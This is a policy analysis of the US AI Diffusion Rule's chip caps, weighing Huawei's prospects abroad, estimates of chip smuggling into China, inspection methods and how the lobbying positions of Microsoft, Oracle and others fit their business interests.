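But the table also shows Huawei 17 per cent ahead on speed per watt in the older generation, and AI developers overwhelmingly bought Nvidia's chips anyway. Speed per watt therefore explains little about what buyers choose. It leaves out price, memory, the connections between chips, software and availability. Anthropic acknowledged that Huawei's complete systems could match or beat Nvidia's on paper, because Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them.

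The 910C's extra power use would also cost little compared with the price of a chip. Matching one GB200 takes about 3.2 of the 910Cs, which together draw 2,400 watts instead of 1,200. Running the extra 1,200 watts all year would cost about $840 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while an H100 cost about $23,500. A modest discount from Huawei could cover several years of extra electricity. The extra power use matters more where the electricity supply is fixed, because a 100-megawatt site full of 910Cs would do half as much computing as one full of GB200s. This would be a bigger problem for Singapore, which has restricted new data centres to save electricity, than for Saudi Arabia.

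Software was probably a bigger obstacle. Anthropic cited a reported assessment by DeepSeek that Chinese chips and software were years from being a viable alternative. CSIS cited Epoch AI, which found that only two of 263 AI models with known hardware had used Ascend chips. That figure mostly reflects training, which is harder than running a finished model. The Straits Times reported that by September 2026, leading Chinese developers still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips but used more Chinese chips to run the finished models.

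This distinction supports the critics' argument, because many Tier 2 customers wanted chips to run models, not train them. A Malaysian ministry that needs a chatbot for civil servants could probably use Huawei's chips if it could get them.

### Whether buyers would have reached the caps

Demand would probably have stayed below the cap in most Tier 2 countries. CSIS reported, citing SemiAnalysis data, that more than three-quarters of the world's AI data centre capacity was already in the United States and other Tier 1 countries. Only four Tier 2 countries had plans for more than a gigawatt of capacity.

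Malaysia was the clearest exception. Its data centres were on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half of that designed for advanced AI chips. The 50,000 H100s allowed under the cap alone would have needed about 70 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Malaysia's planned AI capacity was more than 20 times that. India planned about 3 gigawatts in total.

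Companies could also have imported chips outside the country cap. A company with national validated status could have held 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, which would need about 450 megawatts, so four such companies could have filled Malaysia's AI capacity. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so they would have used up the allowance at a lower wattage. In the United Arab Emirates, G42 and its data centre arm planned 406 megawatts, slightly less than one company's allowance would need. American cloud companies could have added more under universal status. Whether demand exceeded supply would have depended largely on how quickly BIS approved applications.

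Planned capacity also overstates demand, because developers announce data centres that they never finish. Some of Malaysia's demand came from Chinese companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027. One of the rule's aims was to limit Chinese companies' access to American chips.

Buyers who could not import more American chips could have rented computing power from American cloud companies, at home or abroad, though critics tended to assume they would import Chinese chips. CSIS expected many data centre owners to lease space to American clouds that already had approval, because the owners would have had loans to repay and empty halls designed for Nvidia's newest chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to this prospect, warning that the rule would concentrate the market in a few large cloud companies. That objection is serious, but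 it implies that capped customers would have ended up with American suppliers.

Renting from an American cloud would have been less useful to governments that want their own chips so that no foreign company controls their data. Huawei has since pursued these buyers.

### Huawei's attempts to sell abroad

Huawei had very little to offer when the caps would have taken effect. Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* that in 2025 it approached buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia with only a couple of thousand chips. The chips were its second-best model, because it could not make enough 910Cs. By August 2026, Huawei had been trying for more than a year to sell its chips abroad without completing a deal.

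That month Bloomberg reported that Huawei had bid to build AI data centres for Egypt, another former Tier 2 country. The bid involved 2,008 chips, with roughly the combined training capability of a few hundred of Nvidia's best. One Egyptian buyer could probably have imported that much computing power from Nvidia in a year under the low-volume exception, which allowed about 740 B200s, so the caps would not have pushed Egypt into accepting this offer.

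The US State Department tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Egypt then announced a 200-megawatt, $1 billion data centre based on Nvidia technology, according to *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026). Lee wrote the article for Alhurra, an Arabic-language broadcaster that the US government founded. It is unclear what became of Huawei's bid.

The American project supports the critics' case better than Huawei's offer does. At 200 megawatts it could hold about 140,000 H100s, nearly three times the country cap, so filling it under the Diffusion Rule would have required validated status or an agreement between governments. But the $1 billion price would cover fewer than 43,000 H100s even if none of it went on the building, so either the price excludes most of the chips or the first phase is much smaller than 200 megawatts.

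Malaysia's government may become the first outside China to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones, which would be Huawei's first big success. In September 2026 it was leaning towards Huawei chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to gain more control over national data, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). It had signed nothing, and the number of chips was unclear (Stan, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, 2026). At H100 prices, the whole budget would buy about 21,000 chips, well within Malaysia's cap, but private data centres might have used up the cap first.

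Other plans are less advanced. Huawei was reportedly considering deploying its Ascend AI chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*) and preparing to launch them in South Korea in late 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*). South Korea was in Tier 1, so Huawei evidently saw potential customers even where the rule would have set no cap.

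Chinese technology companies have signed dozens of agreements in the Gulf since 2018, but Lee found that much of the work involved surveillance and smart cities. The largest contract with a published value was a $206 million joint venture. The US government authorised chip exports to G42 and the Saudi company Humain in November 2025, which gave both less reason to look to China.

None of these buyers faced a cap, so their choices cannot show what they would have done if BIS had refused them American chips. They also had a legal reason to avoid Huawei, because the US government warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere could violate US export rules. The evidence is more useful on supply, since Huawei could offer only a couple of thousand chips in 2025 and could not have replaced American suppliers across Tier 2 that year, whatever the demand. Most of the reporting on Huawei's offers comes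 from Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed people but also reviewed documents on the Egyptian bid.

### The longer-term worry

Critics had a stronger case about later years, when Huawei might have more chips to sell. CSIS doubted that Tier 2 countries would simply side with China. It thought richer ones might instead pursue a "Third Way", working together on less powerful systems outside American control. They could design chips for particular industrial jobs or build on RISC-V, a chip design standard that anyone can use, though CSIS accepted that most AI work on RISC-V was at an early stage. It also expected capped countries to rely more on open models, many of them Chinese, which would spread Chinese AI even where the chips were American.

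The timing gives this worry some support. The caps would have run to the end of 2027. According to The Straits Times, Huawei plans to release its Ascend 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028, each with twice the computing power of the chip before it. If Huawei can make them in large numbers, it would have had more to offer as BIS was deciding what limits to set next, and buyers who had been short of chips for three years might have been interested. But a faster chip doesn't solve a shortage of factory capacity, and Huawei was still short of chips more than halfway through the period the caps would have covered.

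The 5G comparison can also support the rule. If customers tend to stay with their first supplier, American companies had the advantage because they were usually the ones that could deliver in 2025. CSIS pointed out that a firm moving from Nvidia to Huawei would have to rebuild software and retrain staff. It expected this to keep Tier 2 customers with American companies only as long as complying with the rule cost less than switching and Chinese alternatives remained weak.

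Countries still had reasons to look beyond American chips after the US government abandoned the caps. Malaysia considered Huawei more than a year later, and said it wanted control over national data. Caps might have strengthened that motive, but so might other American restrictions.

Huawei has also begun to reach foreign customers without exporting chips. In November 2026, a cluster of 950DT chips for foreign customers, costing about $150 million, began operating in southern China, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). On 30 November, Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 computing service to overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). These services still use Huawei's limited supply of chips, and a government that wants to keep its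 data at home is unlikely to rent a cluster in China.

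## Did the rule need chip caps as well as security conditions?

Microsoft wanted to keep the Diffusion Rule's security conditions and drop its limits on quantity, while Anthropic wanted both. BIS needed a reason for the limits even if they would not have sent customers to Huawei, and it had two. The country caps and company allowances were mainly meant to reduce diversion. The limits of 50, 25 and 7 per cent on where American cloud companies could put their computing power were also meant to keep AI data centres in the United States.

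### How chips reach barred buyers

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips directly can get access to them in two main ways. An intermediary can buy the chips, claim that they will stay in a permitted country, and then ship them to China. The intermediary may be a shell company, a broker, or a data centre operator that buys more than it installs. Alternatively, the Chinese company can rent chips in a country such as Malaysia and use them over the internet. Renting was generally legal when BIS published the rule.

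Caps, security conditions and a lower threshold for small orders, which Anthropic wanted, would have affected these routes differently:

| Route | Country cap | Security conditions | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One front company places large orders | Limits the loss if BIS wrongly grants licences | Apply only if the company seeks validated status | No effect, because large orders already need a licence |
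| Many front companies place small orders | No effect, because small orders do not count | No effect | More of them need a licence |
| An approved data centre resells its chips | No effect, though the company has its own allowance | Inspections and location checks may expose it | No effect |
| A reseller in the US mislabels its exports | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A Chinese company rents chips abroad | Limits how many chips are there to rent | Restrict rental for frontier training | Little effect |

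### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 13 times the rule's cap for a single country and roughly a third of China's total computing power. The estimate excludes rented chips.

Epoch blended two estimates. For the first, it listed the alleged diversions of 2024 and 2025, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases, reaching 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sold in a year, then added some for buyers who arranged their own imports, reaching 700,000.

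The answer depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch assumed that officials and journalists had detected about a quarter of the smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Research on tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced the estimate of a quarter.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. According to Epoch, CNAS put smuggling in 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to project a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch borrowed much of CNAS's method for its own grey-market estimate, so any mistake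 in CNAS's approach would affect all three.

Trade records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs figures often differ between countries for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third port, but a sixfold gap is hard to dismiss.

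In January 2025, Dario Amodei doubted that smugglers could hide $10 billion of trade, but these numbers make that view look too optimistic. The alleged cases that Epoch priced total nearly $5 billion, and at similar prices its central estimate would be worth more than $11 billion. Epoch also found that smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025. It attributed part of the increase to new American restrictions, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to smuggle.

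### Who handled the chips

The known cases vary enormously in size. Most of the quantities below are allegations:

| Case | Quantity | Who handled the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers, about 141,000 H100-equivalents | A Southeast Asian company and a network of brokers |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 chips unaccounted for, about 111,000 H100-equivalents | A Singaporean cloud company |
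| Singapore fraud case | $390 million of transactions, about 15,600 H100s | Server buyers in Singapore |
| California | More than $300 million of servers | The owner of a local technology company |
| Houston | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | Hao Global, a US company |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips | Nine people |
| Tampa | 400 older A100 chips, about 126 H100-equivalents | A supposed property company |

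The table includes Megaspeed because of press reports, not a prosecution. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. The gap may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch said it was possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

The Super Micro case is the largest prosecution. American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026, according to Choudhury's *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (2026). Prosecutors allege that brokers sent most of the Southeast Asian company's servers on to China. The only firm figure in the indictment is for April and May 2025, when $510 million of servers allegedly went there. A broker pleaded guilty in autumn 2026, and a co-founder of Super Micro pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases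 Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges false paperwork and shipments through third countries. In another case, in Los Angeles, the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and EconoTimes reports that it looked valid because exports to either country did not need a licence at the time. This supports the rule's worldwide licence requirement, regardless of whether the caps were needed.

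None of the 12 alleged smugglers or companies on Epoch's list is a large American cloud company. Epoch also found that every known diversion went through middlemen. This is good evidence for Oracle and Microsoft's argument that trusted cloud companies were not the source of the problem. A large cloud company rents out its chips for years and has little reason to sell them, and it would notice if tens of thousands went missing.

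But the evidence does not support trusting a company just because it calls itself a cloud provider, as Megaspeed does, or because it is based in the US. A CBS News investigation found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold Nvidia chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

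Most of the alleged trade involved large buyers rather than small resellers. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90 per cent of the computing power on Epoch's list, and both involve buyers that ordered tens of thousands of chips. The Diffusion Rule would have required such buyers to get a licence or validated status.

### Would inspections have been enough?

Microsoft's plan relied on certified data centres and on operators who checked that chips stayed where they belonged. The Super Micro indictment describes how such checks can fail. In August 2025, the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's site. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and the real servers had already gone to China. They also describe a recording from December 2025 in which people used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection.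 The policy analyst Gregory Allen told the House science committee in written testimony that smugglers had used copied serial numbers before.

Electronic checks, such as the signal timing that BIS had suggested, would be harder to cheat. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies to a secure server within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. A dummy server could not send the reply if only the real chip held the necessary cryptographic key. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also recommended location verification in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*.

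Officials might also have caught the buyer before any chips left. According to the indictment, the buyer lacked the capacity to store or use most of what it ordered. Given enough time, an official could have spotted this by comparing its orders with its buildings and electricity supply.

### What the caps would have added

A cap matters most when the other checks fail. If BIS had believed the Southeast Asian buyer and granted it licences, the country cap would have limited it to about 50,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of what it allegedly bought. With national validated status, however, it could have held 320,000 by 2027. The limits were therefore loosest for the companies BIS trusted most, including any that had won that trust by fraud.

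The combined caps were also loose. About 120 countries could each have imported 50,000 H100-equivalents, for a total of 6 million, nine times Epoch's central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China. A smuggler who had used up one country's cap could have tried another, although a huge order from a country with few data centres would have looked suspicious. The caps would have slowed diversion most in busy hubs such as Malaysia.

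A buyer could instead have split its orders among front companies under the low-volume exception. To obtain 141,000 H100-equivalents that way, it would have needed about 83 annual allowances of 1,700, or about 280 if BIS had lowered the threshold to, say, 500. Cases of 1,700 H100-equivalents or fewer make up less than 1 per cent of the computing power on Epoch's list, but this is weak evidence that the threshold hardly mattered, because the smugglers on the list mostly had no licence requirement to avoid and so had no reason to keep orders small. Investigators are probably also less likely to notice small deals. One seller in China told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

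The caps also supported the security conditions, because they pushed large buyers towards validated status. If BIS had removed the caps and changed nothing else, a Malaysian company could have applied for an ordinary licence for 100,000 chips and avoided the conditions. Brad Smith's May proposal to attach the conditions to each data centre would have prevented this, but he did not say whether a hospital buying 50 chips would also have to meet them. If so, his plan would have been much stricter on small buyers than the rule was. If not, BIS would still have needed a threshold, and Anthropic's worry about small orders would have remained.

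Mandatory certification of every large data centre would also have created a lot of work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned of a similar problem if country-by-country deals replaced the rule, because the government could not handle the dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions they would require. A cap is easier to run, because officials can apply it by adding up the licences they have already granted.

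IAPS suggested a middle option, under which importing countries, including allies, would have to uphold American export controls or face strict import limits. Poland would then have had no cap unless it let chips through to China or Russia. This option fits the smuggling evidence better than one cap for everyone, because the known cases cluster in a few places. It would be slower, though, because officials would have to find smuggling before they could impose limits.

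### Renting chips instead of moving them

Large cloud companies matter much more when Chinese customers rent chips. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have trained their models in data centres in Malaysia and Thailand. Caps would have done little about this, because a country could have stayed under its cap even if every chip there was rented to Chinese customers. The rule's security conditions were more relevant, but they restricted rental only for training frontier models, not for training smaller models or running finished ones.

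BIS later dealt with rental directly, without a cap. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will provide Chinese companies with a "significant" amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. That is less than half the 1,700 H100s allowed under the Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception, so a Tier 2 buyer could once have imported, without a licence, an amount that BIS now considers significant. This gives some support to Anthropic's complaint about the 1,700 limit.

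The same rule requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but exempts companies based in the United States if the exporter files reports. BIS therefore accepted part of the argument that American companies are a smaller risk. The exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage over other data centre operators in Thailand, according to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026).

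### Whether data centres would have moved abroad

Anthropic argued that cheap power and subsidies would draw AI data centres abroad unless the rule limited them. Microsoft argued that the limits would hurt construction in the US, because foreign sales helped pay for it. Both could be right, since companies could prefer to build their next data centres abroad and still rely on foreign sales to fund those in the US.

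Early in 2025, companies were mostly building in the United States, though no limit forced them to. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis data, expected North America to have about four times as much AI data centre capacity in 2027 as Asia-Pacific, and about four times as much as Europe and the Middle East combined. That implies nearly two-thirds of the world total. More than ten campuses of about a gigawatt each were due to open in the United States within two years.

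The plans abroad show why Anthropic was worried. In Brazil, Scala Data Centers proposed a 4.75-gigawatt "AI City" beside an idle 3-gigawatt substation. Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, planned a 3-gigawatt campus in Gujarat. In the Gulf, G42 and its data centre arm planned 5 gigawatts across the Middle East, and Google was considering 3 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia. Abundant energy was a large part of the attraction in Brazil and the Gulf. But most of the largest Gulf projects had not begun earthworks.

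The Gulf plans grew after the government dropped the rule. In May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and its partners planned to use 1 gigawatt of it for Stargate UAE, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. By September 2025, they had also announced nearly 7 gigawatts of sites in the United States. If one American company had owned all of these sites, the first 200 megawatts in the UAE would have been less than 3 per cent of its capacity. The full gigawatt would have been about 12.5 per cent, well over the rule's 7 per cent limit. The real calculation would have been different because several companies were involved, but the limit could have mattered for a project of this size, even though most of the planned capacity was in the United States.

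It is less clear that such limits would have moved the projects to the United States. CSIS expected other Tier 1 countries to take much of the business, above all Australia, which had about 3 gigawatts of capacity planned. The 25 and 7 per cent limits did not distinguish between the United States and other Tier 1 countries. Only the 50 per cent minimum favoured the United States over its allies, and Microsoft already expected to meet it.

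Microsoft's funding argument is also hard to test, because Smith gave no figure for the profit from foreign sales. Microsoft planned to spend up to $40 billion on AI infrastructure outside the United States that year, so foreign business would have helped pay for American data centres only if it brought in more than Microsoft was spending abroad. The argument is more convincing over a decade, which gives data centres time to earn back their cost, than over one year of heavy construction.

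After the rule was gone, some members of Congress still wanted to limit where AI infrastructure could be located. On 31 July 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the commerce secretary and the secretary of state. They asked that the replacement rule encourage companies to keep most of the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States, and set strong security requirements for data centres abroad. They pointed out that the American share of world chip production had fallen from 37 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent.

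Their request was narrower than the Diffusion Rule's 50 per cent minimum, which covered all of a company's AI computing power, and it did not include country caps. Under their request, Microsoft could still have built data centres in Poland for running finished models, the kind Smith most wanted to defend. The request also fits the facts better than the chip comparison might suggest, because the United States still had more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity. A minimum would therefore have guarded against a future move abroad without requiring much immediate change.

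In 2026, drone attacks on data centres added a risk that the companies had barely discussed. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that in early March drones directly struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) identified the drones as Iranian and quoted Amazon as saying that the strikes had caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply. Three weeks later, drone attacks disrupted Amazon's service in Bahrain again, and the company was helping customers move to servers elsewhere, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026).

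Security conditions such as guards, staff checks and windowless server rooms do not protect a data centre from drones. A limit on how much of its computing power a company can put in one country at least reduces what it can lose in an attack there. But BIS had not designed the tiers around the risk of war. It put Taiwan in Tier 1, where the 7 per cent limit did not apply.

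## How far each firm's position matched its business

The Diffusion Rule's quantity limits mattered most to companies that had, or had promised to put, a lot of computing power in Tier 2 countries. All four firms that rented out computing power abroad (Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle) criticised the rule. Anthropic, which asked the government to keep it, had no cloud business. Commercial interest explains Oracle's position best. It is a weaker explanation for Microsoft's change of mind and for the difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions.

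### What each firm had at stake

In the year before the rule, the cloud companies committed large sums to Tier 2 countries, above all Malaysia. Oracle (2024) announced plans to spend more than $6.5 billion on a public cloud region there. *Malaysia bags another cloud deal from U.S. Big Tech* (Lim, 2024) reported commitments to the country of $6.2 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. It also listed $9 billion from Amazon in Singapore, $1.7 billion from Microsoft in Indonesia and $1 billion from Google in Thailand. Microsoft planned to spend $2.2 billion in Malaysia and had paid $95 million for land near Johor, the state next to Singapore, according to *Malaysia's Data Center Boom*.

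| Firm | Sold cloud services abroad? | Known Tier 2 commitments, early 2025 | Owned or rented its chips | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No, only access to its models | None of its own | Rented | Keep the rule and tighten it |
| OpenAI | No, only access to its models | None of its own | Rented | Keep three tiers, with more countries in the first |
| Microsoft | Yes | Malaysia, Indonesia, Poland, UAE | Mostly owned | Drop the quantity limits, keep the security conditions |
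| Amazon | Yes | Malaysia, Singapore | Mostly owned | Ease limits on "natural allies" |
| Google | Yes | Malaysia, Thailand | Mostly owned | Lighten the burden on American clouds |
| Oracle | Yes | Malaysia | Owned chips, leased buildings | Withdraw the rule and start again |

The dollar figures cover different periods and include land, buildings and ordinary servers, so they can't be converted into numbers of chips. They are also a poor guide to how strongly a firm opposed the rule. Amazon and Oracle had promised to invest almost the same amount in Malaysia, but Amazon's chief executive said only a few sentences about the rule on television, while Oracle published three polemics against it.

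Oracle's cloud business in 2022 was an order of magnitude smaller than Microsoft's or Amazon's, according to *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, SemiAnalysis, 2025). Because the rule limited the share of its total computing power that a company could place in certain countries, the same project in Malaysia could use up a small part of Amazon's limit but a large part of Oracle's.

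For the location limits, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted only chips owned by a company, its parents or its subsidiaries. Anthropic and OpenAI owned almost none, so the limits could affect them only through their suppliers. Oracle leased its buildings but owned the servers inside, so the limits still applied to it.

### Two clouds under the same limits

The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) found no precedent in the export regulations for the limits on universal validated status, which are 7 per cent for any one Tier 2 country and 25 per cent for all Tier 2 countries combined.

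One hypothetical American cloud provider has a million H100-equivalents, nearly all in Tier 1, while another has 100,000 and has grown partly by serving customers in Southeast Asia.

| H100-equivalents | Large cloud | Small cloud |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 750,000 (75%) | 55,000 (55%) |
| Other Tier 1 countries | 200,000 (20%) | 15,000 (15%) |
| Malaysia | 30,000 (3%) | 20,000 (20%) |
| Other Tier 2 countries | 20,000 (2%) | 10,000 (10%) |
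| Limit for Malaysia | 70,000 | 7,000 |
| Limit for all of Tier 2 | 250,000 | 25,000 |

The small cloud has fewer chips in Malaysia than the large one, but nearly three times as many as its limit allows. If a new customer in Johor needs 20,000 chips, only the large cloud can install them. That cloud could add about 43,000 in Malaysia before it had to build elsewhere.

For its existing 20,000 Malaysian chips to make up only 7 per cent of its total, the small cloud would need about 286,000 chips, which means adding 186,000 in Tier 1. At the $23,500 per H100 that Anthropic's figures imply, the additional chips would cost about $4.4 billion, compared with $2.35 billion for all the chips it owns now. After that, every further chip in Malaysia would require about 13 more elsewhere.

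Under the rule, a company could not "transfer or install" more than its share. It is unclear whether a company already over the limit would have had to remove chips or only stop adding them.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet released with the rule, estimated that the 7 per cent would likely amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips". If that meant chips in a single country, a company would need nearly 2.9 million chips in total for its 7 per cent to reach even 200,000. Officials evidently had the very largest cloud providers in mind.

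The small cloud had another option, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also let American companies apply for national validated status. That status came with a fixed allowance that would easily have covered the 20,000 chips in Malaysia, but the company would have had to give BIS lists of its customers. It is unclear how BIS would have treated a company that wanted national status in Malaysia and universal status everywhere else.

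A small cloud provider with nearly all its chips at home would have had little trouble with either limit, but one with a large share abroad would have had difficulty.

### Oracle in Malaysia and the Gulf

Two days after BIS released the rule, SemiAnalysis wrote in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) that Oracle was "way over the limitations" and stood to lose the most. It expected Microsoft, Google and Amazon to gain. All three would keep well over half of their computing power in the United States and more than 75 per cent in Tier 1, so they could take on customers that local companies in Tier 2 could no longer supply.

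Patel and colleagues called this "regulatory capture" by the three firms, a term that usually means companies have gotten a regulator to serve their interests. Their analysis gives good reasons to think the three firms would benefit from the rule, but no evidence that the firms had asked for it.

SemiAnalysis's later figures support its claim about Oracle. Ontiveros and colleagues reported that Oracle committed to more than 2 gigawatts of data centre capacity between November 2023 and January 2025. If 2 gigawatts of that capacity were in the United States and full of AI chips, the 7 per cent limit would have let Oracle put about 150 megawatts in Malaysia, not counting its older sites. The largest cluster that Oracle shared with ByteDance was due to reach 600 to 700 megawatts by mid-2026. If that cluster was in Malaysia, owning about a quarter of its chips would have put Oracle over the limit.

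A more direct figure comes from TubeGraph, a website that posts video summaries. According to its summary of an interview with SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel, Oracle had planned to put 20 per cent of its capacity in Malaysia. The summary appears to be machine-made, so the number is only a rough guide. All of these estimates come from SemiAnalysis, which sells its models to AI labs, cloud companies and their financial partners. Outsiders can't easily check the estimates.

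Oracle's business with ByteDance gave it a second reason to dislike the rule. Ontiveros and colleagues believed ByteDance was Oracle's largest customer for AI chips, and wrote that most of Oracle's AI capacity in Southeast Asia was widely thought to serve ByteDance. With validated status, Oracle would have needed permission to rent chips to ByteDance for frontier training. National status would have let Oracle avoid the percentage limits, but it would have put ByteDance on a customer list at BIS.

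Glueck did not mention ByteDance in his January post. His examples of ordinary cloud users, such as banks, fairly described most customers, but probably not the one that used the most chips.

Oracle leased space from DayOne, formerly the international arm of the Chinese data centre company GDS. This could have been another complication, because the Bureau of Industry and Security warned applicants that it might want written assurances from other companies involved in running a data centre.

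Oracle's complaints about the Gulf fit its business less well. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send any quantity of top AI chips to Saudi Arabia or the UAE. Under the Diffusion Rule, small orders needed no licence, and a cloud company could cover its larger sites with a single universal approval. Patel and colleagues therefore expected a "far more permissive regime" for the Gulf. Glueck still objected in February that Saudi Arabia and the UAE were not in Tier 1. Oracle may have wanted even easier access, but the rule he criticised would already have made access easier than it was under the existing one.

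Oracle kept expanding in Southeast Asia after the government dropped the rule. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) reported that Oracle would lease DayOne data centres on the Indonesian island of Batam, on plots that could support at least 120 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for about 86,000 H100s. Under the 7 per cent limit, Oracle would have needed 1.2 million H100s in total to own that many in Indonesia.

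### Microsoft in Poland, the Gulf and Malaysia

In Poland, Microsoft looked much more like the large cloud. If it had spent all $700 million of its expansion there on H100s, it would have bought about 30,000. A company would need about 425,000 in total to keep that many within the 7 per cent limit, and a quarter of Microsoft's $80 billion budget for that year would have bought twice that total. Its older Polish sites would have used up some of the room, but the new project seems unlikely to have reached the limit.

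Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was developing AI data centres in the UAE with G42. The rule could have reduced Microsoft's paperwork there. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, said on *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk podcast about the rule, that Microsoft had needed an export licence for every shipment and that universal status would replace all those licences. He thought this made things easier for the largest American cloud providers.

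Malaysia may have been different. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that Microsoft's planned investments there would take it "right up against the line", so it could not take over capacity that other companies had to give up. But they also thought the large American clouds were highly unlikely to reach the limits. Microsoft's public plans fit that view better, because the $2.2 billion it planned to invest in Malaysia was less than 3 per cent of what it intended to spend worldwide in a single year. However, SemiAnalysis tracks individual data centres and may have known of plans that Microsoft had not announced.

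### Why Microsoft turned against the limits

Microsoft had a reason to defend the rule if it would have gained competitors' customers as a result. In January, Brad Smith came fairly close to defending it when he said the company could comply fully, but by late February he wanted the limits removed.

The change of administration may be one reason companies complained about the rule. Heim wondered on ChinaTalk whether they were complaining because the rule would really hurt them, or because a new government was arriving and they could now "protest at full throttle". He said he had never seen such a public backlash against export controls.

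Smith wrote Microsoft's February post for the Trump administration. He opened by praising a speech by Vice President Vance, and argued that the rule would hinder efforts to reduce the trade deficit. But this audience explains the post's timing and wording better than it explains the requests. Halligan (2025), in *Microsoft urges rule change on US exports of AI chips to Gulf*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that Trump's officials were considering stronger restrictions along with simpler rules, so Smith was not just repeating what the government had already decided.

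He also had good reason to think the rule might survive. On 30 January, Gibson Dunn advised companies to start preparing because it expected the new administration to implement much of the framework. Companies have more reason to lobby for changes to a rule if they expect it to last.

Smith's requests would have suited Microsoft better than either the full rule or no rule. He wanted to remove the limits that might restrict Microsoft and keep security conditions it was well placed to meet. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant for RAND, said on ChinaTalk that the largest cloud providers had big legal teams and were already certified under FedRAMP. A smaller competitor would have had to spread the cost of auditors, guards and staff checks over fewer chips.

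Smith may still have been sincere. Someone with no stake in Microsoft could have supported the same package, because smuggling was a real problem and no large American cloud company was the smuggler in any known case.

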